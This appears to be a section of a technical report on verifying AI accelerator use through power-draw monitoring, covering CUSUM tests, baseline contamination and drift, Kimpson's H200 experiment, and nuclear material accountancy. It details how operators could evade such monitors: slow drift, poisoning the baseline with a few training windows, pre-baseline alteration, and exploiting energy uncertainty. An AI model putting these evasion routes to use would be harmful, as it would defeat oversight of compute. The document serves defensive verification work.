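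Sokolov and colleagues favour a local limit too, on the chance of a false alarm in the next m readings given that there has been none so far. With hourly readings, limiting this chance to 1% in any 30 days guarantees an average of at least eight years between false alarms. But a long average, however long, does not limit the chance of a false alarm in a particular month.

E-detectors provide part of this protection automatically. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b. If b is the number of readings in 100 years, the chance is at most 1% in the first year and 5% in the first five. A similar bound holds when the end of monitoring depends on the readings, for example if the operator retires chips that run hot. Conversely, Ramdas proves that any rule satisfying this more general bound is equivalent to an e-detector with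 a threshold. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also limits the chance of a false alarm by fixed times, in addition to the average time to a false alarm, when working out which changes a test can detect.

Accelerators also do not stay in service for 100 years. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) makes a similar point about short production runs, where the ordinary average is not well defined because inspection stops when the run ends. It instead uses an average truncated at the end of the run. For accelerators, a more useful guarantee would cover the expected number of false alarms across the fleet over a chip's service life. If each chip averages 100 years to a false alarm, 10,000 untouched chips would produce about 500 false alarms in five years. A verifier can plan for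 that number if each alarm leads to an inspection. If an alarm wipes a chip's keys or blows its fuses, the stricter guarantee is easier to justify, even though detection takes longer.

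## Recording the baseline and keeping it honest

All the figures given so far for false alarms and delays assume that the baseline describes an untouched chip. A sequential test can detect only departures from that baseline. If an operator makes the 5-watt alteration before the verifier starts recording, the baseline predicts 505 watts instead of 500. The residuals then scatter around zero, and the test will never detect the alteration, however many readings it adds up.

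An alteration made while the baseline is being recorded also shifts the baseline, which makes the alteration harder to detect. If the operator makes a change that causes a 0.5σ shift halfway through the recording, the baseline rises by half that amount, leaving only 0.25σ to detect. The hourly CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ then takes 22 days to raise an alarm instead of 85 hours.

Nothing may change while the baseline is being recorded, a requirement statisticians call the noncontamination assumption. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*, give a test for this. It splits the baseline at every possible point, compares the readings before and after each split, and takes the largest difference. In a baseline of 1,000 hourly readings, a 0.5σ change at the midpoint produces a difference of about eight standard errors.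 A 0.1σ change produces one of only about 1.6, which often occurs by chance. The test assumes independent readings, and it cannot detect an alteration present from the first reading, because both sides of every split contain it.

### Frozen and self-updating baselines

The verifier can record the baseline once and never change it. Nothing the operator does to the chip later can then affect the baseline, but the chip's readings will drift away from it as the chip ages. Suppose wear and dust raise the chip's power by 0.001σ an hour, or a hundredth of a watt. After 250 hours the shift passes the CUSUM's reference value of 0.25σ and the sum begins to climb, triggering an alarm less than three weeks after the baseline was recorded. If the inspectors find nothing and reset the sum but keep the old baseline, the next alarm follows about four days later.

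Normal behaviour can also change faster than that. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on facility-level power, cite a production cluster where slowdowns lasted for whole training jobs. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied a CUSUM to the prediction errors of a software agent's model of its surroundings. The false-positive rate exceeded 95% before the experimenters introduced any drift, because the normal level of error kept changing.

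A frozen baseline also keeps its initial error, which differs from chip to chip. An average over all possible baselines hides the bad ones, so *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends stating what share of possible baselines would meet a minimum standard. With 1,000 hourly readings per chip, for example, the verifier could promise at least 30 years between false alarms for about five chips in six, but could not promise 100 years for all of them.

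Updating the baseline as readings arrive deals with both ageing and the initial error. A common rule, applied every hour, is

new baseline = 0.99 × old baseline + 0.01 × reading

Under the same drift of 0.001σ an hour, the baseline falls behind the chip until the gap reaches 0.1σ. At that point the baseline's hourly correction, a hundredth of the gap, equals the drift, so the gap stops growing. After a year the chip has moved almost 9σ, or nearly 90 watts, but the residuals still average only 0.1σ.

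A CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ takes 2.7 years to detect a constant 0.1σ shift from a frozen baseline. It would take even longer with an updating baseline, because updating also cancels the long runs of high readings that might have triggered an alarm. A CUSUM tuned to 0.1σ would raise an alarm within two to three months. But if the operator halves the rate of drift, the gap shrinks to 0.05σ, which equals that test's reference value, so its sum no longer tends to rise. The chip's readings would still drift by more than 4σ in a year.

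Updating this quickly also weakens the test against sudden changes. If someone makes the 5-watt alteration in one step, the baseline absorbs half of it within 69 hours. The CUSUM tuned to 0.5σ rises by about 8 on average in that time and then falls back, so it usually doesn't reach its threshold of 22. Some designs stop updating the baseline while the sum is high, which helps against a sudden alteration but does little against a slow one, because a slow one barely raises the sum.

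In general, the gap settles at the hourly drift divided by the update weight. Drift stays hidden if this gap is smaller than the reference value, so the limit on hidden drift is the update weight times the reference value. With a weight of 0.001 and a reference value of 0.25σ, the limit is 0.00025σ an hour, or 2.2σ a year. Ageing faster than this causes false alarms, while an operator can escape detection by tampering more slowly. If ageing and tampering move the readings at the same rate, no choice of weight can separate them.

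Industrial statisticians often use a self-starting CUSUM, whose baseline is the average of all readings so far. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) explains that this method has exactly the intended average time to a false alarm if the noise is normally distributed, even without a long baseline recording. However, it can miss a change that comes early. If the 5-watt alteration comes after 1,000 clean hourly readings, the average moves slowly and detection takes only about ten hours longer than with a fixed baseline. If it comes after 100, the average moves by half the shift within the next 100 hours, and the sum usually peaks well below the threshold.

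Another option is to delay adding readings to the baseline. Boniece and colleagues' method expands the baseline with only the older readings and tests recent ones against it. With a delay of 1,000 hours, a sudden 0.5σ alteration stays fully visible for that long, and the CUSUM needs only 85 hours to detect it. The example drift leaves a gap of 1.1σ instead of 0.1σ. But as Boniece and colleagues acknowledge, a weak change that the test doesn't catch in time still ends up in the baseline.

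### A limit on how far the baseline may move

Makers of smoke detectors face the same problem. Dust in the sensing chamber slowly raises the signal, so many detectors raise their alarm threshold to compensate. A slow fire could also raise the threshold. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Fire Detection and Alarm Systems* (2024), which adopts the international standard ISO 7240-7, limits this compensation. It assumes that any dangerous fire raises the signal by at least a quarter of the alarm threshold per hour. A detector without compensation would respond to such a fire within four hours, and one with compensation must respond within 6.4 hours. For fires that raise the signal at least this fast, the threshold may not rise above 1.6 times its original value.

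The standard requires no response to slower fires. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda, who worked for the detector maker Xtralis, point out that a fire taking five hours to develop could go undetected indefinitely. They also warn that the standard doesn't require a detector to undo its compensation, so a day of smoke from a forest fire could leave it insensitive afterwards. Xtralis sells a detector without drift compensation, but both gaps follow from the rules as written. The first gap matters more for accelerators because an operator, unlike a fire, can learn the rate below which no response is required and stay under it.

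A cap on total movement is harder to evade. Suppose the verifier lets an accelerator's baseline move no more than 1σ from its original value. With the example drift and an update weight of 0.01, the baseline reaches the cap after 46 days. It then behaves like a frozen baseline, and the CUSUM raises an alarm about two weeks later, when the chip's readings have moved by roughly 1.5σ. Slower tampering takes longer to reach the cap but can't move the readings much further without an alarm. Ordinary ageing will also reach the cap eventually, so the verifier has to budget for inspections of ageing chips.

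### How a baseline failed on a real GPU

Kimpson showed in an experiment how a baseline can fail, although the aim was to detect undeclared training rather than tampering. A probe on the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples a second. The declared work was idling, reading prompts with a small language model, and generating text with it. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its rhythm and frequency spectrum.

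The monitor scored windows with an isolation forest, a model that splits the data at random and treats a window as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Kimpson fitted the model to 680 windows, all of declared work. The threshold was the score exceeded by 5% of another 340 windows of declared work, recorded on a different day. The monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

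On the test day, Kimpson ran 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between stretches of declared text generation. The monitor caught all 188, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. In tests on single windows, the model flagged at least 99.9% of training under each of five kinds of disguise, none of which Kimpson had adapted to this monitor.

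There is much less evidence about false alarms. The monitor raised none in 0.475 hours of declared text generation and one in 8.35 hours of idling, and the test day included no prompt reading. The text generation result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. At the idling rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. To show with the same confidence that a chip averages less than one false alarm a year, a verifier would need three chip-years of declared work without an alarm. A fleet of 1,000 chips could supply that in 26 hours, provided their false alarms were independent.

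Kimpson then repeated the tests with faulty baselines. The monitor either raised false alarms on declared work or raised no alarm when training took place.

| Fault in the baseline | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both recordings | Flagged, but most episodes began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idling | Loud |
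| Idling and prompt reading missing from the fit, but idling included when setting the threshold | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| 18 windows of training added when setting the threshold | Missed every window of the hidden run most similar to declared work | Fewer windows flagged | Silent |
| 50 windows of training added to the fit | Missed every window of one common kind of training | Fewer windows flagged | Silent |

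A loud failure is a nuisance, but the verifier can at least see that the baseline is wrong. The silent failure in the second row began with an honest mistake, which was leaving idling out of the first recording. The model built from that recording gave idling very high scores, so including idling in the second recording pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training too, and hidden training raised no alarm.

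The 18 windows amount to 90 seconds of training in half an hour of recording. They are enough because the threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, and 18 is 5% of the enlarged set of 358. The training windows fill that top 5%, so the threshold rises to the level of their scores. A stricter limit on false alarms makes this kind of corruption easier. With the threshold at the top 1%, four windows, or 20 seconds of training, were enough.

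An average is much harder to corrupt. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) tested a monitor on detecting a rise in an event rate from 10 to 40. Replacing a random 10% of the baseline with readings from the faulty process raised the estimated normal rate to only 10.8. Detection delays grew modestly, and the monitor missed no changes. For a CUSUM on power, shifting 5% of the baseline readings by 0.5σ would move the baseline by just 0.025σ. A verifier who sets a threshold from the highest scores in a recording therefore needs to guard that recording especially closely.

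Kimpson also found that declared work looks different from one day to the next. A baseline made from ten windows of a single run flagged 29% of text generation on other days. The change of day explains only part of this, because such a small baseline is imprecise and also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from its own run. The full baseline, which combined recordings from several days, flagged 5 of 850 text-generation windows over five days. Idling was less stable, and the monitor flagged 0.1% of it on one day and 9% on the next.

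The margin between normal and hidden work was narrow too. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score in the hidden run most similar to declared work was 0.658. All these results come from one GPU running one small model, and an operator serving many models would need a far larger baseline.

### Errors that longer watching cannot remove

Even an honest recording leaves the verifier unsure how much power the declared work should use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation this uncertainty allows. A power meter measures total energy, but the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data, the voltage and where the data is stored. The operator controls all of these. If the declared work costs less than the verifier has to allow for, the operator can spend the difference on undeclared work:

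hidden operations ≤ (spread in cost per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

On an NVIDIA A100 whose declared number format the verifier has checked, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per declared operation. The chip's overhead power varied by 41 watts, and the most efficient hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the variation in energy per operation leaves enough energy for hidden work equal to 90% of capacity, and the variation in overhead power leaves enough for another 26%. The total is 116% of the chip's declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed 100% because it may use a faster number format, and this amount just fits into the 58% of the time that the declared work leaves free.

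This upper limit assumes the worst value of every quantity at once. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work might have used. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and the upper limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the one above | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
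|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip is loaded and running, so its overhead is never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The lower figures depend on strong assumptions. Rerunning the declared work gives 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and energy use carries over between machines to within 0.05 picojoules. No deployable method yet lets a verifier observe the clock independently, and without that observation the limit stays near one. The figures in the last two rows assume limits on what the operator might be doing, which a power meter can't confirm.

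Longer monitoring does not reduce any of these figures. It averages out the meter's random error, which Kimpson and colleagues ignore by assuming a perfect meter. The remaining uncertainty is systematic, because the operator can keep the energy used per operation low for as long as the monitoring lasts. Similarly, a constant measurement error can hide a constant loss of plutonium. The total amount of hidden work grows with time, since each figure is a share of capacity. At 0.059, an operator could hide about three weeks of full-capacity work per chip every year.

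### Witnessing, testing and renewing the baseline

The most direct protection is for inspectors to witness the recording, controlling what the GPU runs and keeping custody of the probe and the data. Kimpson compares the task to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare each warhead with a template and the hard part is proving that the template is authentic. Screening recordings afterwards with a classifier is a poor substitute. One candidate classifier, trained on another group's recordings, labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training.

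Witnessing keeps undeclared work out of the baseline, but the chip may already contain an alteration. Comparing it with other chips of the same model would expose only a large alteration. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy cost of an operation differed by 2–3% between A100s of the same type. For a chip that draws 500 watts, this is 10 to 15 watts, enough to mask a 5-watt alteration. The verifier would therefore have to examine some chips physically before recording the baseline. If 1% of a large fleet had alterations that an examination could recognise, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one altered chip with 95% probability.

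The recording should also cover several days, because extra hours on the same day don't average out that day's conditions. Suppose each day shifts a chip's power by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2σ. A baseline from one day will typically be wrong by about 0.2σ, however long the recording. If the baseline is too low by that much, the hourly CUSUM gives a false alarm about every two months instead of every 100 years. Averaging 16 days reduces the typical error to 0.05σ, and a baseline too low by that amount gives a false alarm about every 15 years. Every kind of declared work has to appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to set the threshold. Kimpson also advises holding back some declared work to test the finished monitor, since a missing kind of work may otherwise go unnoticed.

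A monitor that raises no alarms may be working well, or it may have failed. To help tell which, the verifier can run a positive control, deliberately creating something the monitor should detect and checking that it raises an alarm. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of windows containing known, undisguised training, while the monitor blinded by idling flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the failure. The same control would not have exposed the monitor corrupted by 18 training windows, which still flagged over 99% of undisguised training but missed the hidden run completely. Passing a control is therefore good evidence that the monitor would catch a violation only if the control is at least as hard to detect as that violation.

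A suitable control for the 5-watt alteration would be a small 5-watt electrical load whose current also passes through the probe. The verifier could switch it on at times the operator cannot predict and expect an alarm after about 85 hours. If the monitor detects 59 such controls in a row, the verifier can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of changes of this kind. A self-updating baseline must exclude readings taken during a control, or the extra 5 watts will become part of the baseline. This control tests the probe, the baseline and the threshold together, but it can't reveal an alteration already present when recording began.

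Even a good baseline needs renewing as the chip ages. The verifier can do this at each inspection by rerunning the original tasks under supervision and comparing the results with the first witnessed recording. The drift of 0.001σ an hour would add up to 2.2σ over three months, which a few hundred independent readings would show clearly. If an operator removed the alteration just before the inspection, power would suddenly fall by the same amount, and the CUSUM for falls in power would detect this within about half a day.

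The measuring equipment can drift as well. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda faced this problem when they built a chamber for testing smoke detectors over many hours. Two detectors controlled the smoke level continuously, while a third sampled only occasionally, so it stayed clean enough to check the other two. A verifier could likewise keep a reference probe in storage and use it only at inspections.

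Inspectors should keep the original recording after each renewal. If they compared the chip's readings only with those from the previous inspection, an operator could add a change of 0.1σ between visits and pass each time, although the total would reach 1σ after ten visits. A comparison with the first recording would show the whole change but not whether ageing or tampering caused it, so inspectors should find out the cause before they accept the new readings as normal.

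## What nuclear material accountancy learned about slow losses

Nuclear inspectors have worked since the 1950s on telling a persistent loss from a persistent measurement error. Their hardest case is the reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. A large plant handles about ten tonnes of plutonium a year, mostly as liquid in tanks. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). Someone could take that much over a year by removing 200 grams each working week from a weekly flow of 250 kilograms.

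### The material balance

Inspectors look for such losses with a simple sum:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If a plant starts the week with 450 kg of plutonium, receives 251 kg, ships 251 kg and ends with 447 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. The true MUF is zero unless material has leaked, got stuck somewhere or left the plant unrecorded, but measurement errors move the calculated figure away from zero. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets the alarm limit at 1.645 times the standard deviation of MUF. A loss must then reach 3.29 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of triggering an alarm.

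Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's large Rokkasho plant, which had not yet been built. With one balance a year and a 1% measurement uncertainty, a loss of plutonium would have to reach 246 kg to be detected, more than thirty times the IAEA's goal.

A yearly balance is also slow. To take a full inventory, the operator stops the plant, cleans out the equipment and measures what comes out, which Lyman says takes about a week. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator measures the plutonium in the tanks while the plant runs and closes a balance every few days. The *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* considered this practical because more than 95% of the plutonium in process sits in vessels that operators already measure for their own purposes.

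### From correlated balances to independent residuals

Frequent balances produce a series of numbers that a CUSUM could add up, but successive balances are not independent. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) worked out the correlations for a model plant at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre. The plant closes a balance every five working days, and each MUF has a standard deviation of 4 kg.

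Two kinds of measurement error affect the correlation between balances in opposite ways. Each closing inventory is also the next period's opening inventory, so measuring it 2 kg too low makes one MUF 2 kg too high and the next 2 kg too low, which lowers the correlation between neighbouring balances. Calibration errors raise the correlation because they shift every balance in the same direction until someone recalibrates the instruments. In the Karlsruhe model, the correlation is 0.13 between neighbouring balances and 0.41 between balances further apart, where only calibration errors matter.

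In 1958, K. B. Stewart proposed a way to deal with the shared inventory. At the end of a period, the accountant has two estimates of the plant's contents, the book value (opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments) and the new measurement. Stewart started the next period from a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. If the errors of different measurements are independent, the resulting balances are uncorrelated.

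Persistent calibration errors need a more general method. The accountant predicts each MUF from all the earlier ones and keeps only the difference, called the MUF residual or MUFR:

MUFRᵢ = MUFᵢ − expected MUFᵢ given MUF₁, …, MUFᵢ₋₁

Dividing this difference by its standard deviation gives SITMUF, the standardised independent MUF. This is like subtracting φ times the previous residual from an autocorrelated power reading, except that the prediction uses the whole history. The prediction's weights come from the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every balance and the covariance of every pair. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, found by Richard Picard, in which the accountant factors Σ into a triangular matrix C times its transpose and multiplies the list of balances by the inverse of C. The results are independent, have a standard deviation of one,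 and can be used directly in Page's test, the CUSUM.

The transformation gradually absorbs a constant loss, just as it absorbs a constant calibration error. If every balance in the Karlsruhe model were exactly 6 kg, the residuals would be 6, 5.2, 3.1, 1.9 and 1.2 kg, and only 0.3 kg by the tenth balance. Each new balance of 6 kg makes a 6 kg calibration error more plausible, so the prediction moves closer to 6 kg, like a self-updating baseline. When the loss stops, the prediction is too high and the residuals turn negative, so Avenhaus and colleagues tested the residuals for falls as well as rises.

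In return, the residuals are much better at showing sudden losses. Once the prediction accounts for the calibration error, the standard deviation of the residuals drops from 4 kg to about 2.5 kg. If the inspector allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per balance, an 8 kg loss in a single period sets off an alarm about one time in seven with the original balances and about one time in two with the residuals.

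### Why more frequent balances do not find more

Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that 60 balances are no better than one for detecting a careful diverter, even though they contain more information. The result assumes a fixed period, a fixed chance of a false alarm over that period, and a diverter who wants a fixed total M and can divide it among the balances in any way.

The argument starts with an inspector who somehow knows the division **m** = (m₁, …, mₙ). By a classic theorem of Neyman and Pearson, the best test is then a weighted sum of the balances, with weights **m**ᵀΣ⁻¹. Its chance of detection is

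Φ(√(**m**ᵀΣ⁻¹**m**) − z)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm chance. The diverter wants to make **m**ᵀΣ⁻¹**m** as small as possible while still taking M in total. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how small it can get:

**m**ᵀΣ⁻¹**m** ≥ M² / σ²(total)

where σ(total) is the standard deviation of the sum of all the balances. The diverter reaches this minimum by taking from each period an amount proportional to that period's row total in Σ, which means taking most where the errors are largest and most widely shared. Against that division, the inspector's best weights turn out to be all equal. The best test is therefore to add up the balances.

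When the inspector adds them up, every intermediate inventory cancels:

(I₀ + D₁ − I₁) + (I₁ + D₂ − I₂) = I₀ + D₁ + D₂ − I₂

Here I is an inventory and D is receipts minus shipments. The sum is the balance the inspector would have obtained without taking the intermediate inventory. A test on the sum detects a loss of M with the same probability however the diverter divides it, so neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

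An example from Avenhaus and colleagues shows the trade-off. Over two periods of the model plant, a test of the overall balance has a 95% chance of detecting a 19.9 kg loss, however the loss is split between the periods. Testing the two residuals separately detects it 88% of the time if the diverter takes half in each period, and more than 99% if the diverter takes everything in the second.

The result also applies to dividing a plant into smaller accounting areas. Shoman explains that this does not raise the chance of detecting a loss spread across the areas, and may lower it. Smaller areas do help to locate a loss, and more frequent balances help to catch one early. They also detect abrupt losses better, but the theorem assumes a patient diverter who avoids those. According to the abstract of *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, no procedure can be both the most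 sensitive and the most timely.

### The Karlsruhe study

Inspectors who want both therefore have to compare how tests perform on particular patterns of loss. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) had compared the SPRT with two versions of Page's test on the expected time to detection and the chance of detecting an abrupt loss. The Karlsruhe study compared more tests over a longer series of 60 balances, covering 300 working days, or a year and a half of operation. Avenhaus and colleagues set every test to have a 5% chance of raising at least one false alarm in that time. They preferred this to fixing the average time to a false alarm, partly because the IAEA has to state at regular intervals whether material is missing.

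They also assumed that nobody recalibrated the instruments during the 60 balances, and this assumption dominates the results. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the general rule for the sum of n measurements:

variance of the sum = n² × (systematic variance) + n × (random variance)

In the model plant, the random errors in the total of all 60 balances come to 6 kg, because most of them cancel. The systematic errors come to 154 kg, nearly all from a 1% calibration error in measuring the incoming solution, which brings in 15 tonnes of plutonium over the period. The total of the balances therefore has to exceed 254 kg before the inspector can raise an alarm.

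The table shows the chance of detection for three of the tests. The running total test raises an alarm if the sum of the balances so far exceeds a limit that changes each period.

| Loss and how the diverter divides it | Running total | CUSUM on original balances | CUSUM on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over periods 1–40 | 12% | 9% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg over periods 11–50 | 7% | 9% | 96% |
| 50 kg over periods 21–60 | 6% | 9% | 99.9% |
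| 50 kg in eight single periods, every fifth from the 11th | 6% | 9% | 94.5% |
| 50 kg, almost evenly over all 60 | 8.5% | 9% | 5% |
| 500 kg, almost evenly over all 60 | 90% | 94% | 26% |

The CUSUM on residuals is nearly perfect when the loss covers 40 of the 60 periods. When the same loss covers all 60, the test raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing were missing. The overall balance is the best possible test against a loss spread over all 60 periods, but even it detects a 50 kg loss only 9% of the time and a 500 kg loss 94% of the time. For the 8 kg that the IAEA wants to detect, the formula gives a detection probability of less than 6%.

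The reversal comes from the systematic calibration error, which is typically 2.6 kg per balance and always in the same direction. A loss of 50 kg spread over 60 periods is only 0.8 kg per balance. An inspector who has never seen the plant without the loss cannot tell how much of a steady imbalance is calibration error and how much is theft. But if the first 20 periods are clean, their average gives the calibration error to within about 0.2 kg per balance, and a loss of 1.25 kg per balance that starts afterwards stands out. In effect, the residuals test for a change in the imbalance and the total tests for its size, so a constant calibration error spoils only the test on the total.

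An inspector can also detect a loss that runs from the first period to the fortieth, but the alarm comes late because the evidence is the drop in the balances after the theft stops. On average it comes between the 49th and 50th balances, about ten periods after the diverter has taken the full 50 kg. If the loss instead starts in period 21, the alarm comes on average between balances 31 and 32, when about 14 kg is gone. If the theft starts on the first day and never stops, the balances show no change from either a start or a stop.

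Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that no single test was best and suggested running two, one on the sum of the balances and one on the residuals, with the false-alarm allowance divided between them. Together the two tests detect most loss patterns, but no test detects the evenly spread loss of 50 kg well.

Better measurement would help far more. If the operator recalibrated after every balance, and each calibration had an independent error, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 154 kg to 20.8 kg. The overall balance would then detect a 50 kg loss spread evenly over time about 78% of the time. Recalibrating against the same faulty reference standard would help much less, because the standard's error would remain after every recalibration.

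### Later comparisons and present practice

The transformation into residuals depends on Σ, and Avenhaus and colleagues left open how much an error in Σ would matter. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) included the uncertainty in Σ when comparing a once-a-year test on the total with frequent tests, both single-balance limits and CUSUMs, on original and transformed balances. Avenhaus and Jaech had considered only random error. According to Shoman, Burr and Hamada showed that even with systematic error, more frequent balances do not improve the chance of detecting a spread-out loss.

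The systematic part of Σ is the hardest to estimate. Inspectors take their own measurements of randomly selected items and compare them with the operator's. Each inspection yields many examples of random error but only one of the systematic error, which stays the same throughout the visit. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues with five inspections of ten items each, the estimated size of the operator's systematic error was uncertain by about 50%. Where systematic error dominates, an inspector who underestimates it by half and sets the limit for 5% false alarms will get about 20%.

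Later work has also used other plant data. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, simulated a plant with 13 vessels and ran a CUSUM on the residuals from each vessel and another on the overall balance. For a sudden loss from one place, taking the largest of the 14 CUSUMs worked better than averaging them, as it does when combining channels of chip telemetry. Burr and colleagues say that the Avenhaus–Jaech result still applies with the extra data. Each vessel is a smaller accounting area, so the overall balance alone can still be the better test for a loss spread over many vessels and periods.

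MAPIT, a free software package from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows what practitioners now use. It calculates MUF and its standard deviation, the running total of MUF, SITMUF and Page's test. Shoman recommends applying Page's test to SITMUF when the pattern of loss is unknown, and notes the practical advantage that SITMUF's alarm thresholds depend only on the number of balances, not on the plant. By default, the September 2024 version draws one systematic error for each instrument and keeps it for the whole simulation. The 154 kg figure is based on the same assumption.

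The IAEA's goal is still hard to reach with these methods. Frey, Bakel and colleagues state in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that at plants the size of Rokkasho, even the most optimistic near-real-time methods in use have a low chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. The chance is lowest at the front of the plant, where the accounts start from estimates of how much plutonium the reactor produced.

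Measurement problems have also caused alarms in real data. Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, analysed 19 five-hour balances from a trial with uranium at the Barnwell plant in the United States. The material was in tall columns whose pulsing made their contents hard to measure, and Beedgen assumed random and systematic errors of 20% each. Page's test raised no alarm, but a power-one test did at the eighth balance. Beedgen then averaged five hourly readings for each inventory and corrected measurement errors in one column, after which no test raised an alarm.

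### Shortfalls at real plants

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the safeguards system, collected cases in which large amounts of material went unaccounted for. The explanations that emerged were innocent, but they took a long time to find.

At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks. The operator noticed this soon after the plant opened in 1988 and installed a system to measure the residue in place. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so even if they showed all of the missing plutonium in the equipment, the IAEA couldn't rule out that someone had taken 8 kg. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and recover the powder. The operator resisted until an outside group, the Nuclear Control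 Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. In November 1996, after spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had, since 1977, measured 206 kg less plutonium than reactors were estimated to have sent there. The difference was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

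The case closest to a sudden change is the leak at THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A pipe broke that fed one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming solution, and 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped. The safeguards staff saw the first sign in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the operator confirmed the leak a month later. Spread evenly over nine months, 190 kg is about 5 kg a week. In the Karlsruhe model, a CUSUM on residuals would normally detect a new loss of that size within a few balances.

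The operator and European inspectors said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP. After the leak, the operator said that its accounting system provided overall balances and was not designed to track material more quickly. The solution also leaked before it reached the tank where it would have been measured, so it never entered the later balances, and closing them more often would not have revealed the loss. The loss appeared instead in the comparison with the amounts that reactors were thought to have sent, which are much less certain.

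### What carries over to accelerators

The clearest lesson for chips is that watching for longer soon brings little benefit. Suppose a verifier's hourly power readings have a random error of 10 watts, and the baseline is wrong by an unknown constant amount, typically 1 watt. The verifier averages the readings to look for a steady extra draw that began as soon as the baseline recording ended. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, the smallest draw the verifier can detect is 3.5 watts after a month and 3.3 watts after either one year or ten. Averaging reduces the random error but not the constant error, which is the larger of the two after about a hundred readings. A verifier collects that many hourly readings from a chip in about four days, whereas a nuclear plant that closes its balance weekly needs about two years to produce a hundred balances.

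The lesson from recalibration also applies to chips, as a reason to rotate equipment. If the 1-watt error comes from the probe and the verifier installs a different probe each week, a year of readings can reveal a steady draw of about 0.6 watts. The probes' errors must be independent, and the verifier must have recorded the baseline with many probes. If only one probe recorded the baseline, its error stays in every residual.

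The Karlsruhe CUSUM found slow losses because some balances came from a period when the plant had no loss. A witnessed baseline gives a chip verifier the same advantage from the start. That advantage is lost if the operator alters the chip before the baseline is recorded, just as it is lost in a plant where diversion begins on the first day. In the Karlsruhe model the calibration error stays fixed, so any change in the imbalance is suspicious. Chips also change as they age, so a change in a chip is weaker evidence of tampering.

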